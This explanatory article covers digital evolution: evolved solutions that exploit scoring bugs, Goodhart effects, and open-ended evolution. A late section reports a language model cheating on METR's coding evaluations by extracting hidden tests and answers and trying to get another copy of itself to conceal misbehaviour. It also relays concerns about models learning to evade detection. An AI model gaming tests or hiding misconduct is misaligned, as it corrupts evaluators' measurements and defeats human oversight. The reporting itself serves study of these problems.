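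Babak Hodjat encountered an unexpected design in software while testing a system that evolved sets of rules. The test task was a multiplexer, in which some inputs determine which other input to pass on. One solution seemed to have too few rules to be correct, so Hodjat's team suspected an error in the scoring. They tested it on every possible input, and it was right each time. It worked because of the order in which the system evaluated its rules. In general, if a system tries rules in sequence and stops at the first that applies, a later rule can omit any condition that the earlier ones have already dealt with. The same rules could therefore fail in a system that evaluated them differently.

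This case limits Bird and Layzell's argument about simulation. A simulated circuit cannot pick up a radio signal that nobody programmed, but evolution can exploit properties of the software that its users overlook. For example, the virtual creatures of the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims gained speed from errors in the simulated physics.

Some unexpected solutions are robust. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors to see whether they would drive towards a lamp using a textbook solution, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Spinning worked better despite differences between individual robots, and robots that spun were less likely to get stuck in corners. A much larger share of the possible genomes also produced spinning, while the textbook method required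 a delicate balance between the two wheels. Someone who had sampled random genomes beforehand could probably have predicted the spinning.

### Matching human inventions

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, and his colleagues listed eight criteria for calling a machine's result "human-competitive". The criteria do not depend on what the experimenter expected, and a result needs to meet only one. For example, it can match or improve on a patented invention, deserve publication as a new scientific result regardless of how it was produced, or compete successfully against people in a regulated contest. Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the ST5 antenna for an award based on these criteria.

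One of Koza's own examples is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The genome was a program that added components to a trivial starting circuit, and a standard circuit simulator tested the result. One evolved filter had the repeating ladder of coils and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. The system had the components, a way of connecting them and an accurate simulator, but nobody had given it this layout. The patent shows that the design was once inventive, but an engineer who knew Campbell's filter could have predicted that a search for good filters might arrive at it.

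AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, applied the same idea to machine learning. Earlier systems mostly arranged components that people had designed, such as the layers of a neural network. AutoML-Zero started with programs whose three parts were empty. One part was for setting up memory, one for making a prediction and one for learning from the correct answer. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions, and the evaluator measured how accurately each program predicted examples it had not learned from.

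On simple tasks, evolution rediscovered linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. On harder tasks, it rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. When training examples were scarce, some programs added random noise, which resembles a technique people use to stop networks from memorising their data.

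The programs could use about 65 mathematical operations, including arithmetic, trigonometry, random number generation, and vector and matrix multiplication. None of these computed a gradient or defined a network layer, so evolution had to assemble both. But the designers supplied matrix multiplication, which is the main operation in a neural network, and the division into predicting and learning. Real's team found that evolution did better than random search over the same kind of programs, and that its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. In BFF, by contrast, random search with well-chosen byte frequencies found the first replicators faster. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve replace the random mutations with changes written by a language model.

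## Why does evolution often raise the score without doing the task?

Layzell's radio circuits passed their evaluation without being oscillators. Lehman and colleagues think such gaps between what an experimenter wanted and what the score rewarded are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. The gaps matter so much because selection favours anything that raises the score, including exploiting scoring errors, and a program can often reach such an error in fewer steps than a real solution.

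### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims published a set of virtual creatures whose bodies and controllers had evolved together. Each creature was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Sensors in the blocks measured joint angles, contact and light, and a network of simple processing units turned these signals into forces at the joints. The genome was a graph of linked nodes, each describing one block, its joint and the processing units inside it. A node that linked to itself produced repeated parts, such as a row of similar legs, each with its own copy of the controller.

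Sims typically used 300 creatures per generation, kept the best fifth and ran each population for 50 to 100 generations. He scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. The swimmers paddled with flippers, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. Separate runs scored on the same behavior often ended with completely different gaits.

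In the first attempts to evolve walking, the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to travel further. When a 20-metre pole topples without sliding, its centre of mass moves 10 metres sideways, which gives an average speed of one metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller pole moves further, so every mutation that lengthened the body raised the score.

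The swimmers exploited an error in the simulated physics. Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each small time step. For a weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the step length and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy of a weight swinging once per second grows by about 4 per cent each second. At ten swings per second, it grows about fiftyfold each second. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts therefore gained energy from the error and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others hit two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

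Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has video outtakes of the "unexpected methods of cheating". In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey later repeated his work on ordinary PCs and pointed out deficiencies in ready-made physics engines.

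### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, with the number of tests passed as the score. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes what he and the other developers learned from its failures:

- A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. GenProg had only five tests to pass, such as requesting a page, and it removed the whole function.
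- The tests for a sorting program checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order.
- Another set of tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing.
- A limit on processor time was supposed to catch infinite loops. Some programs slept forever, which uses no processor time.
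- Two parts of a test system interpreted error codes differently, so a program that always crashed counted as correct.

According to Lehman and colleagues, deleting the file gave every program in the population a perfect score, so selection could no longer favor working programs over broken ones.

GenProg also produced real repairs. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls it an existence proof that a computer can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. But researchers ran GenProg and three other tools on a benchmark of faulty programs, checked the patches against formal specifications, and found that the tools were generally much more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one.

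Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable attached to two drums. The controller sets the brake pressure on the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), it had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes smoothly, without overloading the brakes, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The controllers were applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, as a five-digit counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The evaluator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle stop. Feldt warns in the paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because every evolved program depends on it.

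Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answers. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been right. That rule would be right only half the time if the order were random.

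### Avida programs that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs become robust to harmful mutations. Programs that performed rewarded tasks copied themselves faster, which complicated the study, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida removed it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

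Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers and to copy quickly when they received others. In Discover (2005), he describes them as deciding to "play dead".

Programs can evolve to pass the test without deciding anything or knowing that a test exists. Suppose one mutation makes a program copy itself faster on all inputs, and a much rarer mutation makes it copy itself faster on all inputs except the test numbers. Ofria's procedure in Avida removes every program with the common mutation and none with the rare one, so only improvements hidden from the test can spread. If a program with the rare mutation copies itself 10 per cent faster than its 3,600 neighbours, its descendants make up half of the population after about 86 generations, provided the population mixes freely.

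### Selecting on a score that contains error

A simple model shows why a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. Let a candidate's score be S = V + E, where V is its true value to the experimenter and E is the error in the score. Assume that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. The average true value of candidates with score S is then:

E[V | S] = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

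The E before the square bracket means "average", not the error. The variance, written var, measures how widely a quantity spreads. The formula follows from the standard rule for predicting one normal quantity from another, which multiplies S by the covariance of V and S and divides by the variance of S. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is var(V) and the variance of S is var(V) + var(E). So true value accounts, on average, for the same share of a high score as it does of the variation in scores between candidates.

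If var(V) is 1 and var(E) is 4, that share is one fifth. Candidates that score 10 have an average true value of 2, and the other 8 points are, on average, error. The next table applies this to the best candidate in a random sample.

| Candidates tested | Best score, on average | Its true value | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

Testing a thousand times as many candidates adds 3.6 points to the score but less than one point to the true value, V. Someone who could measure V directly would find a candidate with a V of about 3.2 among the first thousand.

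Even so, a higher score means a better candidate in this model. That can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much less rare than under a bell curve. For example, if the error's probability density falls as 1/|E|³, errors above 20 are only four times rarer than errors above 10. With a normal error of variance 4, they would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer. If true value still follows a bell curve, a score of 100 is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value. The average true value at a high score S is then roughly 3/S, which is about 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100, so the highest-scoring candidates are barely better than average.

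*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those candidates instead grows without limit. Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice. They were studying language models trained on learned scores, and the two scoring models they examined mostly appeared to be light-tailed.

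Software bugs can easily cause errors far outside the normal range. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that let it collect points on the first level indefinitely, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. No ordinary improvement in play could match that gain, so selection would keep the exploit.

Such errors are also inherited. If the error were only random noise, averaging four tests of each candidate would cut the error's variance to a quarter. In the example above, true value would then account for half of a high score instead of a fifth. But a program that returns an empty list gets the same undeserved score on every test, and so do its offspring.

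### Why loopholes are often easier to reach

Heavy tails cannot explain the GenProg cases, because the number of tests passed has a maximum. A program that returns an empty list gets the same perfect score as one that sorts correctly. The outcome then depends mostly on whether mutation and crossover produce the empty-list program or the correct one first.

Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what was intended. To sort correctly, a program has to handle every possible list, but one well-placed change can make it return an empty list. If a real repair needs several changes that don't help individually, it is unlikely to appear by chance, as was the case for EQU in the Avida runs that rewarded nothing simpler. A loophole that needs only one change will usually appear first.

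Evolution can also reach some loopholes through a series of small improvements. Sims's falling creatures could gain speed a little at a time by growing taller, whereas a leg helps little until its joints move in a suitable rhythm. The networks in the food experiment needed only enough connections to reverse their last response, while real learning required linking each object to its consequences.

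The bias toward easily reached designs can also produce good results. Watson and Ficici's robots, for example, evolved to spin, which was easier to reach and more reliable than the textbook method. Easy solutions cause trouble when the score doesn't distinguish them from the intended ones.

### When patching the score works

All these failures could be seen as scoring mistakes, and the experimenters often corrected the scoring once they saw them. The table shows what happened after several corrections.

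| Experiment | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Let each creature collapse and settle before measuring its speed | Crawling, hopping and walking |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Fix the errors in the physics | Movement that obeyed the simulated physics |
| Food and poison | Present the objects in random order | The shortcut disappeared |
| GenProg's web server | Add a sixth test | A high-quality repair |
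| Krcah's jumpers | Measure a different part of the body | A new exploit |
| Carbon structures | Forbid atoms from occupying the same point | A new exploit |
| Ofria's test environment | Give mutants varied inputs | A new exploit |
| Ofria's second correction | Track replication rates along each line of descent | Replication rates stopped rising |

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful ones were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They scored nearly ten times better by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and toppling head first, which swung the block that had started lowest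 high into the air. Sims had measured the height of a creature's lowest part. If the computer identifies the lowest part anew at every moment, neither a tower nor a toppling pole scores well, because some part of it is always near the ground.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' well-tested energy model gave an excellent score to a structure with every atom at the same point. They corrected the model, and the next result broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well for the structures physicists normally consider, but the search also tried others.

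Ofria's first correction drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so programs could no longer tell the two environments apart. Programs then evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to copy themselves faster. Ofria's second correction worked because, rather than relying on a separate test, he compared each program's replication rate with its ancestors' and removed any program that would have replicated faster than they had.

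A correction removes the easiest exploit, and selection then favours the next easiest way to score. The correction works if that way is to do the task. In the food experiment, randomising the order removed the only pattern that let networks ignore the objects, but Krcah's correction replaced one rough measure of jumping with another. These examples probably make corrections look more reliable than they are, because researchers usually stop looking for exploits once the results seem right. They also can't correct an exploit they haven't noticed. Anyone watching a simulation can see a pole fall over, but a program that fails only on untested inputs gives the same test results as one that works.

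Some exploits are predictable enough to block before the first run. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests. These checks would have caught several of GenProg's false repairs. He also argues that a repair can be no better than either the search method or the tests, so a stronger search cannot make up for weak tests. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, made use of the problem by proposing that developers use evolved programs to explore difficult inputs and the effects of different requirements before building the real system.

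### A trained model that exploited its tests

Systems that weren't bred this way also exploit their scores. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

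METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

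| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts did not solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The first figure comes from METR's usual method and, according to Transformer, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. But even this figure does not cleanly measure ability, because a failed attempt that involved cheating does not show that the model could not have done the task honestly.

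METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation.

Training is the closest parallel to evolution, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether it did the task or exploited the score. The same pressure exists when a language model proposes the mutations in an evolutionary search, or when an agent rewrites its own code. METR's test cannot show whether this pressure caused GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because it measured only the finished model.

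The two kinds of exploit also arise differently. GenProg's empty list evolved over many trials against the tests it exploited. GPT-5.6 Sol found its exploits during an evaluation that was not used to select it. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, which no Avida program could do. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. Clearer instructions might therefore reduce cheating in a language model, but they would have made no difference to Sims's creatures.

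Ofria's experiment is closest to METR's main worry about later models. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If developers train away only the misbehaviour they can detect, the undetected kind can remain, as it did among Ofria's programs. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions there.

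## Why do evolving systems stop producing new things?

Digital evolution tends to slow down and stop even when nothing is wrong with the score. Tierra stopped even though it had no score. Ray writes in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of adaptation, it "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". By then the community of programs had arguably become more complex, but most individual programs had not.

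Ray built a successor, Network Tierra, to get past this point. He was certain a bigger memory alone would not help, so he looked for a digital counterpart to the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. His "cells" were threads, separate pointers that run the same program at the same time. Two threads belong to the same cell type if they execute the same instructions. The hand-written ancestor had ten threads of two types. Two threads each copied half the program, and the other eight collected data on eight different computers in the network so that the program could send its offspring to the best one.

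The sensory threads survived once Ray had fixed some faults in the system. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray 1998) also reports that genes were sometimes duplicated, after which one copy served the copying threads, the other served the sensory threads, and the two slowly diverged. In other programs, the sensory work split between two groups of threads, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray called this a first indication that complexity could grow, but he documented only a single increase, with no sign of a continuing rise. Science and Culture Today claims that Network Tierra stalled too, but gives no measurements.

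### Counting the innovations that last

Mutation never stops producing new genomes, so the mere appearance of new ones says little. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting those that persist. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give every component of a system a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which the component exists. In a population of programs, a component can be a genotype, meaning one exact genome. In the fossil record, it is a family of species. Three statistics follow:

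- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that lie in a narrow band just above what luck could explain, again divided by diversity.

Suppose three genotypes are present, aged 10, 4 and 1. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 15/3, or 5. If the band runs from 3 to 5, only the genotype aged 4 counts as a new success, so new activity is 4/3.

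Bedau and Packard's group runs a "neutral shadow" beside the real system to find out how much could be due to luck. Whenever a program in the real run reproduces or dies, one chosen at random does the same in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same in both. A genotype in the shadow can therefore last a long time only by chance, and the group subtracts the shadow's activity from that of the real run.

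| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | All shadows, and Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2, bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions |
| 3, unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. It did not reach class 3 at any setting the group tried.

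*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) describes two simpler systems that levelled off early. Evita resembles Tierra but allows no parasites. It made most of its gains in copying speed at the very start of the run, then drifted randomly among equally good variants. In Bugs, agents hopped around small blocks of food. Three major innovations appeared in the first fifth of a run, followed by the same kind of drift. In the fossil record, by contrast, diversity and total evolutionary activity have grown faster than linearly since the Cambrian. Bedau and colleagues expected Tierra to behave like Evita, but they did not measure it.

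The comparison with fossils is less even than it looks in the table. Nobody can run a shadow of the biosphere, so the group assumed that any family which left fossils was well adapted. Recent rocks also hold more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. "Unbounded" here means growing at least in proportion to time, so diversity that rose with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it would eventually pass every limit. No computer can meet this requirement for long, because its memory is finite. Tierra's memory of 60,000 instructions, for example, holds at most 750 programs of the ancestor's length.

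### A system that passed the test

Activity can grow without bound even when diversity is limited, provided mean activity keeps rising. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports this result for Geb, Channon's system. Up to 400 agents lived on a grid, each with a neural network that grew according to rules in its genome. They could turn, move, mate and kill, and selection came only from their interactions. Channon counted the growth rules in use, not whole genomes. Over six million time steps and more than 580 million births, mean activity rose far faster than in the shadow, while new activity stayed positive. Seventeen of 20 runs behaved this way.

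The first dominant species in Geb were always agents that spun in circles while trying to fight and mate, each stimulated by its neighbours' signals. Later, "rebels" evolved that picked up the same signals and turned towards the spinners to attack them. After that, the statistics indicated endless innovation, but Channon could tell only that the new species differed from the old ones, not what they did.

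Channon distrusted the test even after Geb passed it, because a shadow that evolves separately for millions of steps may end up with a population unlike the real one. It then no longer shows what chance alone would have produced in the real population. He revised the normalisation to deal with this, and Geb passed again. Maley raised a more basic doubt in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*. He designed toy models until one showed unbounded activity, and that model was so unimpressive that he concluded open-endedness must require more than the statistics measure. The statistics are therefore better evidence that a system has stalled than that it will never stall.

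### What brings evolution to a halt

Bugs is the clearest case of a world that left its agents no room for further improvement. The agents had more than 10³¹ possible genomes, but their food lay in blocks of three by three sites. They improved mainly by cycling through more of the sites in a block, which let the block feed more agents, and a cycle could include at most nine sites. This limit could have been worked out before the run, and the number of possible genomes did not raise it.

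Richer environments lead to more elaborate programs. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues let Avida programs run two threads and evolved 200 populations in each of three environments. One rewarded only copying, one rewarded 12 logic operations, and one rewarded 80. The two threads evolved to differ more in the work they did when there were more operations to perform. However, the runs lasted about 9,000 generations, and even the richest environment rewarded a finite number of operations.

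Bedau and colleagues suspect that life avoids such limits because organisms create new niches for one another, and they doubt that more space or time would have changed the outcome in Evita or Bugs. *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* states Ray's similar belief that great increases in complexity require an evolving ecological community. This is plausible but unproven. Tierra had parasites and programs that exploited them, but it still stopped producing new things. According to *Creativity in Evolution*, theorists had concentrated on how individuals reproduce and said little about how to build an environment in which those individuals affect one another.

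Local optima stop evolution even when better solutions would be rewarded. A population is at a local optimum if every small change makes its members worse. Cicala and colleagues gave each of 32 polynomials its own population of Z80 programs. Together, those populations solved at most 15 of the polynomials, even though each polynomial had 32 times as many programs as when one population was divided among all of them. Partial credit probably didn't help because a program can print a nearly correct number while being far from a working loop.

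Mutation sets a limit on length. If each instruction has a probability u of being miscopied, a program of L instructions comes out intact with probability (1 − u)^L. Ofria and colleagues used a u of 0.0075, at which 47 per cent of copies are intact for a program of 100 instructions and 64 per cent for one of 60. Suppose a program reproduces s times as fast as its rivals, and any miscopied instruction destroys this advantage. It can hold its place only while

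s × (1 − u)^L > 1

With s = 2, this allows 92 instructions. Biologists call this limit an error threshold. Real programs can be longer because many of their mutations are harmless, but the threshold still appears in practice. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish found one in a mathematical model of an evolving ecology. The model moved to a different class of activity when the mutation rate rose above the threshold.

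Selection for short code can also make later improvement harder. The Avida programs with two threads used 40 per cent fewer instructions than programs restricted to one, because both threads ran some of the same code for different purposes. The two-thread programs then adapted more slowly, because few mutations in shared code suit both uses. The mutation rate that evolved to zero similarly brought an immediate benefit but reduced the capacity to improve.

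The three runs of Geb that failed did so because they lost diversity. In two, the population nearly died out, and useful rules disappeared with the agents that carried them. In the third, only one species remained, and a harmful gene spread through it until its members did nothing but turn and try to kill. When Channon added a few agents from other runs, they quickly displaced that species. The world's rules still allowed progress, but the agents that had remained could not lead to it.

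It is harder to prove that progress stopped because of the representation, meaning that the genome cannot express the next improvement. Cicala and colleagues attribute part of the ceiling they observed to the 32-byte limit on program length. Yet when they used 64 tasks instead of 32, programs of the same length evolved to evaluate sixth-degree polynomials by reusing one short calculation inside another. At least some of the original ceiling was therefore due to missing intermediate steps rather than lack of room. Progress curves flatten in the same way whatever the cause, so the only way to identify the cause is to change one thing and see whether progress resumes.

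### Selecting for difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried removing the goal from the fitness function. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how far its behaviour lies from the behaviours most similar to it:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they first appeared. Without the archive, the population could return to old behaviours and be rewarded for them again.

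The test used simulated robots in a maze, and a robot's behaviour was the place where it ended up. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2, while one that reaches an empty corridor 10 and 12 units from the nearest others has a novelty of 11. The usual fitness function would reward closeness to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, that reward led robots into a dead end near the exit, which they could leave only by moving away from the exit.

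| Selection in the hard maze | Runs that reached the exit, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 3 |
| Random | 4 |

Comparison with the random baseline shows that closeness to the exit gave the search no useful guidance in the harder maze. In the easier maze, searching by closeness worked but took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

Novelty search still relies on some of the experimenter's knowledge. The experimenter chose to compare robots by their final positions, and in a maze with closed walls, a search that keeps reaching new positions must eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new positions outside the maze indefinitely, and the advantage over ordinary selection almost vanished. Novelty search helps with local optima, but it cannot create new possibilities once all the different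 behaviours a world allows have been found.

### Keeping the best of every kind

MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the robot that walked on its elbows, combines difference with quality. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described it in 2015, in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*. The experimenter chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of niches. After filling some niches with random candidates, the computer repeats these steps:

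1. Pick an occupied niche at random and copy its occupant with mutations.
2. Test the copy, recording both its score and its features.
3. Find the niche that matches those features.
4. If the niche is empty, put the copy there. If not, keep whichever of the two scores higher.

A copy competes only with the occupant of its own niche, so a copy that scores 2 survives if its niche is empty, while one that scores 5 disappears if the occupant scores 7. Unusual candidates with mediocre scores therefore stay available as parents, and a descendant may later take over a niche far from where its lineage began.

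Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, ordinary selection for the highest score and a variant of novelty search, on tasks that included neural networks and simulated soft robots. MAP-Elites filled more niches with better candidates, and it also tended to find the best single candidate. But its grid fixes the number of niches in advance. Antoine Cully's team, working with a six-legged robot, divided each foot's ground contact into five levels, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, niches. The search filled about 13,000 of them. Once a grid is full, the search can only find better candidates for the same niches, and it gives no reward for novelty that the grid doesn't measure.

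### Opponents that evolve together

Letting a challenge evolve can also keep it from running out. Daniel Hillis did this in 1990 with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. For 16 numbers, the best network then known needed 60 comparisons. When Hillis evolved networks against fixed tests, the best one needed 65. He then evolved the tests as well, scoring them by how often they exposed errors, and the best network needed 61. Easy tests died out, so a network could no longer survive by handling only easy cases.

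Coevolution can also cycle through the same strategies. In a population playing rock, paper, scissors, a majority of rock players makes paper the best strategy. Once paper is common, scissors wins, and then rock wins again. Each new majority beats the one before it, so measuring success against current opponents shows constant success even though no improvement accumulates. The same can happen with any set of strategies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Counting new genotypes may not reveal the cycle, because an old strategy can return in new code.

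A direct check is to play current winners against winners from many generations earlier. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew made this check part of selection with a "hall of fame", which keeps the best player of each generation as a permanent opponent. New players then have to beat old strategies as well as current ones, so they no longer benefit from losing the ability to beat past opponents. But in a game like rock, paper, scissors, there is no better strategy left to find.

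### Generating the tasks with their solvers

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019. It starts with one walker on flat ground and keeps up to 20 pairs of courses and walkers.

1. Each walker trains on its own course.
2. Courses whose walkers do well produce mutated copies, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
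3. The computer discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
4. Every so often it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Moving walkers between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on one knee and then stopped improving. Its copy on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it beat the kneeling one. Without such transfers, POET did not produce and solve its hardest kind of course.

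Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same learning method. The new walkers failed, often by learning to stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. In a second comparison, the researchers led walkers from flat ground to the target course through gradually harder versions. That worked on some of the easier targets but not on the hardest. The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were courses it had already solved, and nobody showed that it could solve a course chosen beforehand.

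Cicala and colleagues found much the same with polynomials. They took programs that solved harder tasks and traced which solved tasks their ancestors came from. They then trained a whole population on one task at a time, following a common route between tasks. This population did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one trained from easy to hard. The researchers learned this less obvious order only from runs that had already succeeded.

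POET also provides the best evidence that a representation can stop evolution from producing new things. Its courses had only a few kinds of obstacle, whose sizes were set by a handful of numbers. In 2020 Wang and colleagues counted how many new courses the system had both created and solved, and found that the count levelled off. When they replaced the numbers with small evolving networks that could draw ground of almost any shape, the count was still rising at the end of the run. But this was one long run, and the walkers, whose bodies never changed, might have reached a limit later.

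### Disputes over what counts as open-ended

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a definition in 2024, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It refers to an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict the next ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

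- Novelty: for any fixed t, however late a product one picks, there is a later one with a larger L(t, T).
- Learnability: for any fixed T, the error L(t, T) falls as t rises.

Coin tosses aren't open-ended under this definition because past tosses don't help to predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable. The cycle of rock, paper and scissors isn't open-ended either, since it stops being novel once an observer has seen it go round and can predict the rest. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, as surprise does.

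The paper then argues that superhuman AI has to be open-ended, because it must produce things that are new to people and that people can still learn from. It counts the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended within Go, but not language models trained on a fixed collection of data. The argument is strongest if superhuman intelligence includes making discoveries without end. A system that surpassed people at every existing task and then stopped would not qualify. Because novelty has to continue forever, no finite run can show that a system meets the definition, a problem the activity statistics also had.

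Wolfram (2026) thinks that an endless supply of forms is in some sense inevitable. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, he studies very simple rules under adaptive evolution and attributes the variety of forms to what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that there is no shortcut to finding a process's outcome. Simple rules often have this property, so random changes to them keep producing complex behaviour for selection to work on. Wolfram presents this as an abstract account of biology's core features, not a model of any particular organism.

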